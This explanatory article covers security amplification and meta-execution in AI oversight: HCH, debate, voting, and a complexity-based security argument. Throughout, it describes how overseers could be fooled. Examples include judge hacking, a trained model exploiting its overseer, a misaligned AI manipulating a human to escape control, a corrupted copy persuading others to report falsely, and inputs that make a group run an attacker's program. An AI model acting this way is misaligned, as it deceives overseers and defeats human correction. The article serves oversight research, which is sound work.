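# Security amplification: making human oversight of AI harder to manipulate

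## Why the human overseer can be attacked

Security amplification is a proposed technique in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. It combines many copies of a judge whom a clever enough message could mislead, with the aim of forming a group that is much harder to mislead than any of its members. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed it as part of a larger plan for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check without help.

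Training an AI system requires a signal of how well it is doing. In Go, a program can supply this signal by counting the score. Most useful work has no such program, so people supply the signal, either by demonstrating the task for the system to copy or by rating what the system did. An *overseer* is a person, or a person with AI helpers, whose judgments train or check an AI system.

### An overseer with helpers

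Some jobs are too large for any one overseer. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a large computer network. Nobody can read all the network's logs, or look at a finished defence plan and be confident that it will work. But a person can split the task "Defend the servers and routers" into questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. These questions can be split further until a person can answer each one directly. A question at this level, such as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious, is called a *leaf question*.

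*Amplification* means having an overseer answer a hard question by delegating parts of it to copies of itself or to AI assistants. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version with a human H and an AI system X. H receives a question, sends X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before sending the next, and then writes a final answer. In the next step, *distillation*, X trains on these questions and final answers until it can quickly predict, on its own, what H would have answered with X's help. The cycle then repeats with the improved X as the helper.

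In the network example, X at first answers at random, so H can do useful work only on log lines that H can judge without help. Once X has learned to judge log lines, H can use X to judge a whole afternoon of traffic on one server, and X then learns to do that too. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering a question with access to a model M. The method repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). Christiano and colleagues got this to work on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, and training was at worst modestly slower than ordinary training on correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm replaced H, so the experiments had no overseer whom anyone could fool.

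If the cycle ran forever, it would approach a hypothetical system called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a model of a good answer, meaning the answer a human would give if they could put sub-questions to copies of themselves, who could do the same, and so on. For the network, one security analyst at the top would have ten copies of herself working on parts of her question, with a hundred copies below those. Six levels down, a million copies would each be looking at a few log lines.

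*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a shorter route through the same kind of tree. In a *debate*, two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. For example, one debater claims that the network is clean, and the other claims that an intruder controls the mail server and points to Tuesday night's traffic. When the first debater explains the traffic as a routine backup, the second narrows the dispute to a single log line that no backup would produce, and the judge reads that line and decides. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical analysis treats the judge as limited but free of error.

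In both amplification and debate, a human reads a log line at the bottom of the tree, and everything above depends on that reading. But a web server's log includes text that visitors send to it, so an intruder can choose some of the words the human reads. Even without an intruder, the human's judgment may be unreliable. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that current protocols assume a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, whereas experts are likely to keep disagreeing about some subtasks in difficult research.

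### Mistakes that a vote removes, and mistakes that it leaves alone

Suppose the analyst calls a dangerous log line harmless. If she skipped a digit because she was tired, that is a *random error*, and another copy of her, or she herself on another day, would have got the line right. She might instead assume that anything that looks like a nightly backup is one, although a thief copying files can leave the same trace. She and every copy of her will make that mistake every time, so it is a *systematic error*. An *attack* is an input that consistently makes an overseer behave badly. Attacks often exploit a systematic error, as when the thief schedules the copying for two in the morning to make it look like a backup.

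Amplification depends on each copy being *corrigible*, meaning cooperative with the people in charge, honest with them and open to correction. Besides causing wrong answers, some inputs might end that cooperation. For example, a threat or a clever argument could persuade the analyst to sabotage the group she works in.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) models the human as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. Asking the same question again draws another answer from the same distribution, so repetition brings out whichever answer has most of the probability. If that answer is wrong, more draws confirm the mistake, and the only remedy is to ask different questions.

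Suppose each copy of the analyst errs at random on one log line in a million, independently of the others. A majority of three copies gets a line wrong only when at least two of them err on it, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³ with p = 10⁻⁶, or about three in a trillion. But if ten copies see the same misleading argument, and it works on the analyst, all ten vote for the wrong answer. Voting can also make errors more likely. If a line misleads each copy independently with probability 60%, a majority of three gets it wrong about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

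*Reliability amplification* is Christiano's name for reducing random failures by combining several copies of a mostly reliable judge. Large groups need it because even rare failures add up. If a million copies each answer one question and each fails with probability one in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. If a majority vote of three copies decides each answer instead, the chance drops to about three in a million. Voting is harder when a question has many acceptable answers. Three copies asked how to rearrange the firewall may produce three different sound plans, so they have to discuss the plans and approve one together, and a bad copy that argues better than the other two can sway the decision. Even so, the method is essentially the fault tolerance that engineers build into computers, and it works to the extent that failures are independent.

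Independent judges are hard to get. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as one remedy for belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. The vote helps if the judges start from different beliefs. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that human reviewers share systematic biases, and that AI agents' errors may be even more correlated because the agents share weights and training data. The correlation is strongest when the judges are all copies of a single judge.

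A judge's *security* is how hard it is to find an attack on it. Taking a vote among copies of the judge doesn't change its security, because an input that fools one copy fools them all. *Security amplification* has to make attacks harder to find in some other way, and Christiano's plan is to arrange the copies so that each sees only a small piece of the problem.

### What search does to rare failures

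An analyst whom only one bad defence plan in a million could fool would pass for an excellent judge of defence plans. The trouble starts when an AI system generates plans in bulk and keeps the ones she likes best. If a fraction p of candidates would fool her, the chance that at least one of them turns up in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that every plan in the batch is in fact bad, and that three copies of the analyst vote on each:

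| Bad plans tried | Chance that one gets through, if one in a million fools every copy | Chance that one gets through, if each copy only slips at random, once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in a billion |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3 in ten million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3 in a million |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 3 in a hundred thousand |

A single judgment fails at the same rate in both columns. A vote of three copies withstands a search of ten million plans if their mistakes are random, but even a vote of three thousand would not help against a plan that fools every copy.

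A model trained to predict a human overseer's judgments can rate ten million plans, which no person could do. Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict the overseer's decisions in order to save the overseer's time, and Irving and colleagues expect a learned predictor of human verdicts to judge most debates. A model that imitates the overseer well will also imitate her systematic errors, and it will make them much faster than she would.

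*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a more general form of the same formula, with a separate probability for each query, to study language models that behave well in small tests but misbehave in wide use. The paper covers the rare failures of models, but the same arithmetic applies to human judges. A developer who expects a million queries has to plan for the kind of query that comes up once in a million.

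The search keeps whichever plan the analyst rates highest, so a fooling plan is chosen only if it outscores the honest ones. Exploiting the analyst's errors gives it an advantage, because its rating isn't limited by its merits, as an honest plan's roughly is. Winning a judge's approval this way instead of by being right is called *judge hacking*. It should be more common on hard problems, where there are few good plans to compete with. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pressure in AI-written safety research. Agents trained for human approval learn to avoid the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

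The figure of one in a million is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real rate for a careful, well-briefed person, and only experiments on manipulated judges can narrow it down. Everyday experience probably makes people seem harder to manipulate than they are. Most people never read a text that turns them against their colleagues, but the salesmen and propagandists who try to influence them test few variations and learn slowly from the results. Training an AI system can involve millions of tries, and it is more effective than random sampling because each step moves toward whatever raised the rating before.

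### Where an attack comes from

The most obvious source of attacks is an outside party, such as the intruder who plants text in the logs. If he can obtain an AI system similar to the one that guards the network, he can test messages on it in private and send only the one that works.

An attack can also arise without an attacker. Suppose one copy of the analyst, trying to be helpful, asks her assistants for the most convincing explanation of some odd traffic. They generate a hundred thousand explanations and return the one that other copies of her rate as most convincing. Although everyone involved is honest, the group has searched for whatever best persuades its own members. The explanation may have won because it is true or because it exploits a weakness that all the copies share, and both feel the same to the copy who reads it.

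The model being trained can also exploit its overseer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, starts from the premise that all contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack. AI helpers that stand in for the analyst therefore add their own weaknesses to hers. The essay describes overseers that give feedback as an especially sensitive case, because exploiting them is part of the training objective. The model can do this without hostile intent, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its parameters toward higher reward, strengthens whatever the analyst approved of, whether or not it deserved approval.

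A capable model with aims of its own would be more dangerous. Irving and colleagues accept that a strong enough misaligned AI might talk a human into something dangerous through text. They doubt that a single short sentence could do it, so they would keep statements short and rely on the opposing debater, who can win by exposing the attempt. They also hope that developers would notice the first successful manipulations during training, for instance because the debater who speaks first suddenly starts to win every time. They concede that this would fail if the first successful manipulation let the model escape human control.

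### How one corrupted copy reaches the others

Even among a million copies of the analyst, one corrupted copy can corrupt others, because the copies work by sending each other messages. Each copy reads only a few log lines, but suppose the intruder's text in those lines persuades one copy that the security team is itself the threat and that she should report that all is well. She can include the same argument in her answer to the copy who asked. That second copy is the same person with the same weaknesses, so the argument is likely to persuade her too. She can then repeat it in her next questions to her nine other helpers.

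Limiting the length of messages slows this kind of attack but may not stop it. A short answer that doesn't persuade its reader can still lead her to ask a follow-up question, and the reply can continue the argument. The message doesn't need to be carefully engineered either, because any conclusion can spread if the people who reach it feel obliged to convince others.

Distillation can make the damage permanent. The group's answers become training data for X, and if enough of them are corrupt, the next X will give corrupt answers even when no one is reading the original log line. Copies of this new X then make up the tree in the following round.

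AI systems already raise a version of this problem, because they increasingly work alongside other AI systems. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* calls it "misalignment contamination" when a previously well-behaved model takes up misbehaviour already happening around it, and predicts that attempts to cause this will become adversarial.

Copies that remain corrigible will also try to catch one another's mistakes, and a well-arranged group might isolate a bad answer before anyone builds on it. Christiano is betting that the right arrangement makes the group harder to attack with every round of amplification. Some critics think his arrangement would make the group lose its good judgment. Others would rather keep dangerous inputs away from the overseer, or design debates that tolerate some manipulated answers. They disagree about whether anyone can build a secure judge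 out of insecure ones.

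## Christiano's plan to show each person only small pieces

Christiano's 2016 plan starts from a *policy*, A, a rule that determines how an agent responds to any input. A might be the analyst herself or a model that imitates her, and it answers in about a second. A bad input is one that makes a policy fail to do even roughly what people want from it. This definition is vague, and Christiano expects that some kinds of work may need their own. Security amplification is the problem of using A to build a second policy, A⁺, for which bad inputs are much harder to find. A⁺ can spend a whole day on one answer and consult A thousands of times.

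Developers then distil A⁺ into a fast model, which replaces A, and repeat the process. Distillation brings the time per answer back to one second after every round. If A⁺ spends a full day consulting A, at one second per consultation, an A⁺⁺ built directly from A⁺ would need 86,400 days, or about 237 years, for a single answer.

This process aims to remove the weaknesses that came from the human, and the models do not have to become cleverer along the way. If it worked, developers could safely let an AI system search millions of defence plans for the one the overseer rated highest.

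The plan's main attraction is that nobody has to know what the weaknesses are. Engineers usually secure a program by proving that it meets a specification, or by finding its weaknesses before an attacker does. But nobody can write a specification for sound human judgment, and a cleverer attacker will find weaknesses the defender missed. Christiano wants to change how the copies work so that every weakness is harder to exploit, including those nobody has found.

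### Why the difficulty has to multiply

Each round requires a training run, so developers can run dozens of rounds but not millions. Suppose an attacker needs a million tries to find an input that breaks A, and can make a billion tries a second. If each round adds another million, then after 40 rounds an attack takes 41 million tries, or 0.04 seconds. If each round doubles the number of tries, an attack takes 35 years after 40 rounds and more than 36 million years after 60. Christiano therefore wants every round to multiply the difficulty.

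How hard a weakness is to find depends on the attacker's method and knowledge. One that would take years to find by blind search may be obvious to someone who knows the analyst well. The plan needs only some measure of difficulty that each round multiplies. In *Universality and security amplification* (2018), Christiano suggested one based on how many queries a person would have to sample before finding an attack.

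The first judge has to be fairly secure already. A group that passes a thousand short messages to answer one question has a thousand chances to fail by accident. If one message in a hundred breaks the copy who reads it, about ten copies break on every question, and no arrangement of the others is likely to help. If the rate is one in a billion, only about one question in a million breaks any copy. Christiano thinks people are secure enough to start with, because other people cannot reliably exploit a careful person.

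### Flaws that the loop leaves in place

The loop removes only the weaknesses that came from the human, but training adds others. A model that imitates the analyst perfectly on ordinary log lines may react wildly to a string of nonsense characters that would only puzzle her. The model may also be too limited to represent a secure judge. Christiano leaves both problems to other methods.

Distillation also depends on *informed oversight*, which means that the overseer understands what a model is doing and why well enough to tell good work from work that only looks good. Suppose A⁺ grades the defence plans that the new model writes. If the model has learned that a certain plan leaves one router open, and A⁺ can't discover this, training rewards the flaw. Security amplification can't protect the overseer here, because a second round of it needs a distilled model, which nobody can trust without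 informed oversight.

### Passing messages without reading them

*Meta-execution* is Christiano's procedure for building A⁺. Its basic unit is a *message*, a short text that can contain pointers to other messages or to agents. In the message "Is [red] larger than [blue]?", [red] and [blue] are pointers. A copy who reads it knows that she has two things to compare, but not what they are until she opens the pointers. A message can point to messages that contain further pointers, so a few words and two pointers can represent a log of any length.

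The process begins when one copy receives a question about what the system should do, with pointers to the input and the system's memory. She can open a pointer, create a new copy of herself, send a message to a copy and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked her. She can also include unopened pointers in her messages, which lets her pass on information without reading it.

Copies and messages never change. If someone asks a copy, A, a question, the asker gets back an answer and a pointer to A′, a version of A who remembers the exchange. The original A is still available and doesn't remember it. Programmers call this style functional. Christiano chose it because copies who could alter shared records would need rules about when to alter them, and would have to know those rules from the start. Without shared records to alter, a copy only has to work out a good reply to the message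 in front of her. The functional style also helps with security, because if a message turns A′ against the group, the others can go back to A.

Each copy has a budget of operations. The first might receive a billion, and opening a pointer or sending a message uses one. When a copy asks another a question, she gives the other copy part of her budget and may get back what is left. When her budget runs out, she must reply immediately, even if only to say that she needs more.

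The final reply may also contain pointers, so the system converts it to plain text by asking very small questions. It asks for the first character, then for that character's numerical code, then whether the code is zero and whether it is even. Halving the number and asking again gives the next binary digit. For the letter b, whose code is 98, the answers to "Is it even?" are yes, no, yes, yes, yes, no, no. If a copy replies with anything other than yes or no, the system asks again.

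Under this arrangement, most copies see only what other copies wrote, not the original input that the attacker controls. Each copy tries not to write anything that would make the next one fail, so an attacker has to overcome that effort too. The copies that read small pieces of the raw input don't have this protection, which is why the pieces must be small enough to be harmless.

### A sentence that no copy reads

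Suppose the network's records contain the note "The storage team moved the backup to two in the morning". The analyst wants to know whether the backup explains the heavy traffic at that hour.

The first copy receives the question "Does [note] account for [traffic]?" and asks a second copy what [note] claims. The second copy opens the pointer and finds "a sentence with the list of words [words]". Using a method Christiano sketched for parsing sentences, she divides the list in two and asks other copies for the most plausible meanings of each part. They divide their parts again, until one copy sees only "storage" and another only "team". From their answers, the second copy learns that the first part refers to [x] and the rest describes someone doing [y], so she reports the claim that [x] did [y]. The first copy can then ask whether [y] would produce [traffic], whether [x] has the authority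 to do [y], and whether any other record confirms the claim. She can judge the note without seeing the words "storage team" or "two in the morning".

Christiano's method is slow because nobody knows in advance the right way to divide a phrase, so it tries them all. For a sentence of n words, it asks for the meaning of a phrase 3ⁿ⁻¹ times, or 59,049 times for this eleven-word note. A twenty-word sentence would take more than a billion questions and exhaust the budget. Saving answers would help a great deal, since the note contains only 66 different runs of consecutive words. Christiano also expects the rounds to share the work, with copies in one round dividing a long report into sentences and copies in another dividing the sentences into words.

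### A phrase that breaks the reader

Christiano tested the idea on imaginary weaknesses. In the first, an agent fails completely whenever it reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Revealing the phrase one letter at a time doesn't protect the agent, because after reading "not playing so" it may guess the rest. A powerful enough group might study its own members, discover the weakness and warn them. Christiano doesn't count that as a solution, because the method has to work for a group with modest abilities facing a cleverer attacker.

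In meta-execution, no copy sees the whole phrase from the input. One copy sees "not", another sees "playing", and the copies above them handle "the claim that [x] is not doing [y]". The greater danger comes from the messages the copies write. An attacker could choose an input that leads a copy to write the harmful phrase while working on it.

Since nobody knows which words to avoid, the copies vary their wording at random. If there are ten equally good choices for each of the three words, a copy expressing this thought writes the fatal phrase once in a thousand times. The remaining failures are random, so running the job several times with fresh wording and taking a vote makes them much rarer.

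Random rewording only works if the harmful phrase is rare. Christiano thinks an agent that fails on a phrase as common as "one more" is probably beyond help. Long tasks are also a problem, because given enough chances someone will probably write the phrase, and the group then has to cope with a compromised member. Rewording also preserves meaning, so it can't stop an idea that is harmful however it is worded.

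### An argument that convinces when it shouldn't

Christiano's second test concerns misleading arguments. He assumes that the agent judges human arguments fairly well, so hearing one usually makes its beliefs more accurate. But a more powerful mind might produce arguments that convince the agent without giving it any good reason. In the worst case, such arguments might exist for almost any conclusion.

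The proposed defence is to judge the steps of an argument without taking in the whole. A copy can confirm that "all [p] are [q]" and "all [q] are [r]" imply "all [p] are [r]" without knowing what the letters stand for. Few real arguments are that tidy, but Christiano believes people can usually find a procedure at least slightly more abstract than asking themselves whether they feel convinced, and that this procedure will be more accurate. He thinks experiments with people could settle whether this is true.

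The intruder argues that the security team is the real threat and that the analyst should therefore report that all is well. If she reads the full argument, it might frighten her into agreeing. An abstract outline of it begins with a claim that [group] did [act] and ends with a recommendation to deceive the person who asked the question. A copy who sees only this outline can ask why a fact about one group should justify lying to someone else, so the intruder now needs an answer to that question as well as a frightening story.

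By Christiano's test, an evaluation has gone wrong if the analyst, once she understands everything that happened during it, would no longer think she should have been persuaded. If she learned in advance that she would hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly and end up believing X, she could simply accept X. The review can still fail because one step contained something misleading. For example, a copy may have replied that [x] follows from [a] and [b] only because the contents of [x] swayed her. The group can then divide that step further, as it divided a paragraph into sentences and a sentence into words.

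### Arguments that survive every review

The review might also be wrong. Suppose an argument convinces the analyst. She looks at an outline of how she evaluated it, and the outline convinces her that she was right. She then looks at an outline of that review, which also convinces her, and so on without end. Christiano calls such an argument a kind of *fixed point*, because another round of review doesn't change the verdict.

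A fixed point would limit what the loop can achieve, because attacking the group can never be harder than finding the fixed point, however many rounds the developers run. In the earlier example, an attack on A takes a million tries and each round doubles that number. If an attacker could find a fixed point in a trillion tries, rounds after about the twentieth would add no security.

Christiano finds it hard to think of a plainly wrong argument with this property, and he doubts that "unreasonably convincing" would fairly describe one. If people still accept an argument after examining how they came to accept it, and after examining that examination, they seem to accept it for reasons they endorse.

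The thought experiment called Pascal's mugging may be an example. A stranger asks the analyst for her password and promises to save a billion lives with it. When she doubts him, he raises the number to a trillion. However unlikely she thinks it is that he is telling the truth, he can name a number large enough for the expected benefit to exceed the harm of giving him the password. Someone reviewing her reasoning would find that she multiplied a probability by a benefit and compared the result with a harm, which many people consider the right way to decide. Most people would refuse him anyway, because they can see that the argument ends with a stranger getting the password, even if they can't name the faulty step. A copy who sees only "[chance] times [benefit] exceeds [harm]" has less reason to be suspicious.

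The group may still reject the argument, because a copy could raise the abstract objection that arguments of this form would let any stranger demand anything. If careful review reliably finds such objections, the argument is not a fixed point. But meta-execution doesn't guarantee that the copies will look for them.

Christiano's defence of fixed points is strongest for questions about what people should value, because the best standard available may be what they would endorse after reflection. It is weaker for questions of fact, such as whether the traffic at two in the morning is a backup or a theft, because the answer doesn't depend on what the analyst would conclude, however often she reviewed her reasoning.

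### A reaction nobody can explain

Questions can't be divided into smaller pieces forever. A person may read a question in twenty seconds and answer it immediately, with no idea where the answer came from. Most such intuitions may be sound while a few are badly unreliable. Christiano gives the example of someone who considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture, panics, and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could make a decision depend on that reaction.

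Copies around the person can still examine her reaction. They can put the question to fresh copies of her with the details changed at random, which exposes a reaction that depends on one particular wording. They can look at an outline of the question for signs that intuition is unreliable in such cases, and compare her answers to a range of similar questions. They can also treat her reaction as evidence, so that if she feels something is extraordinarily important, that counts in its favour but does not settle the matter.

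Suppose the feeling arises in 90% of cases where something is that important and in 9% of cases where it isn't. If the chance that it was that important was one in 10,000 beforehand, her reaction raises it only to about one in 1,000. But if the copies vary the question ten times, get the same reaction each time and count all ten as independent evidence, they end up at odds of about a million to one in favour. The ten reactions come from the same person and may share a single mistake, so the copies should treat them as little more than one. They should also give the reaction less weight if an attacker might have chosen the question to produce that feeling. The defence therefore depends on the copies knowing how correlated their errors are, which is hard to learn from inside the group.

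If a reaction passes all these checks, Christiano again asks on what grounds anyone could call it a vulnerability, though he isn't sure people should be unworried about it.

### Attacks on the group as a whole

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. According to *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that a group can be open to attack even if all its members are safe. Meta-execution is *Turing complete*, meaning that a suitable group could carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Langlois suspects that any group useful enough to answer general questions will have this property in practice. If so, some inputs may lead the group to run a program of the attacker's choosing, although each member sees only a harmless fragment.

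Langlois compares this with return-oriented programming, a technique that hackers use against software they cannot modify. The attacker instead takes control of the order in which short pieces of the program's existing code run. In the analyst's group, one copy might work out what a note requests, a second how to carry out [request], and a third how to write [steps] as commands. Together they would write the intruder's program, even though each copy did its own job well.

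The argument shows only that a dangerous input could exist, and Christiano's plan needs only to make such an input hard enough to find. Langlois anticipates this reply. He credits William Saunders, another participant in these discussions, with the point that copies who see very little may also be worse at noticing that something is wrong, so the group as a whole may lose some of the security that each member gains.

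A group can also go wrong without an attacker. In *Universality and security amplification*, one copy asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values, and another copy then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem harmless, but the description is sure to contain mistakes, and a plan that follows it perfectly may include stopping the user from correcting them. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano suggests asking what the group should do given its best guess about the user's values, so that it can still learn more about them. Even when the task is making toast, he would have a copy ask for the fastest way that keeps the user in control. A copy may not be able to tell by good sense alone when a question needs such a condition, and Christiano considers the theory behind it an important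 open problem.

### Why meta-execution can't work on its own

Christiano always thought the biggest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all, and that even if it did, it would be hard to tell whether it improved security. He later wrote in a note added to his original proposal that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own.

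The note gives no reason, but the most likely one is an example from the computer engineer Wei Dai. A good translator cannot list everything she knows about French, because she can access much of it only by reading and translating a whole sentence. Copies of her who each see two words can't reassemble that knowledge. *Universality and security amplification* credits Dai with the example and accepts that some human abilities cannot be divided. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano acknowledges that a critic's comment ruled out some of his arguments about security amplification and forced him to lower his overall goals, though he still believes in a slightly different form of the scheme.

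Other knowledge may not divide into parts. Christiano gives the example of a black box containing a random circuit of 20 logic gates. Anyone trying to work out the circuit eventually has to guess and check. An ordinary machine learning system finds useful rules in a similar way, including rules that work for no visible reason. To match it, a group needs some trial and error too, and then a separate argument that the rules it finds are safe to use.

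Christiano's response is to keep dividing tasks and accept that the copies will lose some skills, which he hopes the group can recover from dictionaries, experts and other outside sources. Dai replied with *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, which won the contest's largest prize, $5,000. It argues that the copies would lose more than their knowledge of French, because knowing how to help someone while leaving that person in control may also be knowledge that people can use but can't break into smaller parts.

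## The argument that attacks get harder with every round

Dai's objection is about what the copies could no longer do, which is a separate question from whether they would be safer. In 2018, Christiano sketched an argument that they would be. The argument assumes some way to score the complexity of a *query*, meaning anything someone sends a person over a text channel, including a long exchange of messages. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on the analyst. By definition, she can safely read any query less complex than kᴬ.

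A group of her copies can take a harder query and break it into pieces. If each piece is simpler than kᴬ, every copy reads something safe and the attack fails. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on the analyst. Developers can then build a group whose members are groups, and the simplest attack on that is more complex again.

Splitting stops at the most basic queries, such as "Is [x] even?", which have no simpler pieces. Christiano writes k⁰ for the complexity of these queries. If one of them is already an attack, splitting can't help, so the argument works only if kᴬ is greater than k⁰.

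### Measuring complexity by chance

To define complexity, Christiano imagines that someone asks him for a random query. He might type random characters, ask about an event in his life, or divide all possible questions into categories and flip coins to choose among them. Half the time, he would think of a random query, imagine a group answering it, and pick one of the subqueries that came up along the way. He considers every method he might use except actively malicious ones. The probability that this procedure produces a query Q is µ(Q), and the complexity of Q is

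k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q).

A query that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a trillion has about 40. Each extra bit doubles the number of tries a random search needs, so a gain of one bit per round would give the growth Christiano wanted. But it matters how much simpler the pieces are. If each round gained only a hundredth of a bit, forty rounds would make the attack just 32% harder to find.

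An attacker rarely cares about exact wording, so Christiano also defines the complexity of a distribution of queries, η. It is the largest value of log₂(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries Q, which is roughly how much luck it takes to draw a sample from η by sampling from µ. Suppose an argument works equally well in 1,024 wordings, each with a complexity of 50 bits. If an attacker picks one of them uniformly at random, the distribution has a complexity of only 40 bits.

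### When a piece is simpler than the whole

Copies of the analyst might ask the subquery "When did [a] happen?" while working out whether [a] caused the traffic, whether [a] came before the break-in, or who was on duty at the time. Call this subquery Q′ and the queries that lead to it, its parents, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Suppose each query has N subqueries.

Half the time, the procedure behind µ picks a random query and then one of its N subqueries. It picks a given parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and then picks Q′ with probability 1/N. Adding up the parents gives

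µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The left side is larger because the procedure can also come up with Q′ in other ways. With N = 16 and parents of 40 bits each, the bound works out as follows:

| Number of parents | Their total probability | µ(Q′) is more than | Q′ has less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2⁻³⁶ | 2⁻⁴¹ | 41 bits |
| 32 | 2⁻³⁵ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 40 bits |
| 64 | 2⁻³⁴ | 2⁻³⁹ | 39 bits |
| 1,024 | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻³⁵ | 35 bits |

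With 64 parents, the subquery is at least one bit simpler than its parent. With 16, the bound allows it to be more complex, so the bound doesn't show that the subquery is simpler. The break-even point is 32 parents, or 2N. A copy who reads the subquery must be left with at least 32 equally likely guesses about its parent, so the subquery has to discard about five bits of information about that parent. Unopened pointers help, since "When did [a] happen?" doesn't reveal what [a] is. Splitting a query into more pieces raises the requirement, to about 11 bits for a thousand pieces.

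The parents don't have to be equally likely, but if one is much more likely than the rest, the subquery may not be simpler than that parent. If one parent has 40 bits and the other 63 have 50, the bound puts the subquery at about 45 bits or less, which is simpler than the rare parents but possibly more complex than the common one. This helps the defender when the attack is a strange query whose pieces also come up in ordinary work.

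Christiano gives two reasons why the real situation may be better than the bound suggests. If the copies vary their queries at random, each subquery has more possible parents. And some subqueries are simple enough that a person would often think of them without starting from a larger query.

### More attacks, each of them rarer

The bound implies only that each attack becomes rarer. Christiano treats the complexity of the simplest attack as equivalent to the number of random queries needed to find any attack, but the two can differ greatly when there are many attacks.

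Suppose the 39-bit subquery in the table is the only query that breaks the analyst, and that one broken copy is enough to ruin the group's answer. Then all 64 of its parents are attacks on the group. Each has 40 bits, so the simplest attack has become one bit more complex, in line with the argument. But the probability that a random query is an attack has risen from 2⁻³⁹ to 2⁻³⁴. The expected number of tries falls from about 550 billion to 17 billion, which makes the group 32 times easier to break by random search than the analyst. Christiano's measure for distributions gives the same result, because the 64 parents have a combined complexity of only 34 bits.

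This happens because every query to the group gives the attacker sixteen chances to reach a dangerous piece. The group does better if the other copies can contain the damage, or if the dangerous subquery is more common than all its parents combined. A subquery that people often think of without starting from a parent might meet that condition, but we can't prove that from the inequality.

Christiano was sure his definition of complexity was not the right one, and expected that someone could improve on it. He suspected that a better argument would need the links between queries and subqueries to form a *small-set expander*, a network in which most links from any small set of points lead outside that set. An attacker then couldn't rely, round after round, on a small set of strange queries whose subqueries nearly all belong to the same set. Nobody has shown that the queries in meta-execution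 form such a network.

### Choosing the pieces

The distribution µ describes someone who picks queries without malice, but an attacker picks the worst query available. The argument allows for this by requiring *every* query above the basic level to split into simpler pieces. Christiano makes this plausible for typical queries, but an attacker will look for exceptions.

For example, the intruder could plant a note that cites an invented rule, "the Halvorsen exemption", as permission to copy the files. A copy may then ask whether the Halvorsen exemption covers [act]. That subquery could hardly have come from any other note, so it keeps almost all the information in its parent. If the parent has 40 bits, the bound allows the subquery to have up to 45. The copies could replace the name with a pointer, but they would have to do this for every unusual detail the intruder might invent, and some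 copy would still have to read the name to find out what it refers to.

Replies cause a similar problem. A copy's query includes everything she reads during the exchange, so ten unrelated replies of 10 bits each can add up to 100 bits. She can pass some replies on without reading them, but each one she reads counts toward the amount she can safely read.

Complexity in bits also measures only how hard an attack is to find by blind guessing. A random string of 20 lowercase letters has about 94 bits, so nobody will guess it by chance. But an attacker who learns after each guess whether the next letter is right needs at most 520 guesses, 26 for each letter. An AI system that can test arguments on a good model of the analyst may get this kind of feedback. The attacker's skill stops mattering only if the copies can read only queries that developers know to be safe.

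### How much a person can safely read

To judge how large that set could be, Christiano considered a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom colleagues had briefed on every danger they could think of. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) to contain no attack, and fairly unsafe relying on 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He wasn't sure where in between the attacks would begin.

If they are the sizes of a complete list of permitted messages, they leave room for very little:

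| Kind of message | Longest message with about 10⁸ possibilities | Longest message with about 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

A limit allows more words if the text is typical English, where most combinations of words never occur. Even so, the smaller limit would rule out most log lines. A copy couldn't read a whole standard internet address, such as 192.0.2.1, because there are 4.3 billion possible addresses.

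Christiano thought it would be easy to test whether a hundred million random queries contained an attack. He estimated that one person could test 200,000 queries a year, so testing them all would take 500 person-years. But he expected to need far fewer queries, because a tester can come up with many at once and try only those that look dangerous. He guessed that even a little selection would turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would reduce the work to between six months and 50 years of one person's time.

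The saving depends on the testers having some idea of what an attack looks like. If nobody has imagined the analyst's worst weakness, the testers may do no better than chance at finding it. Someone else also needs to watch the tester, since a successful attack might convince her to report that nothing happened.

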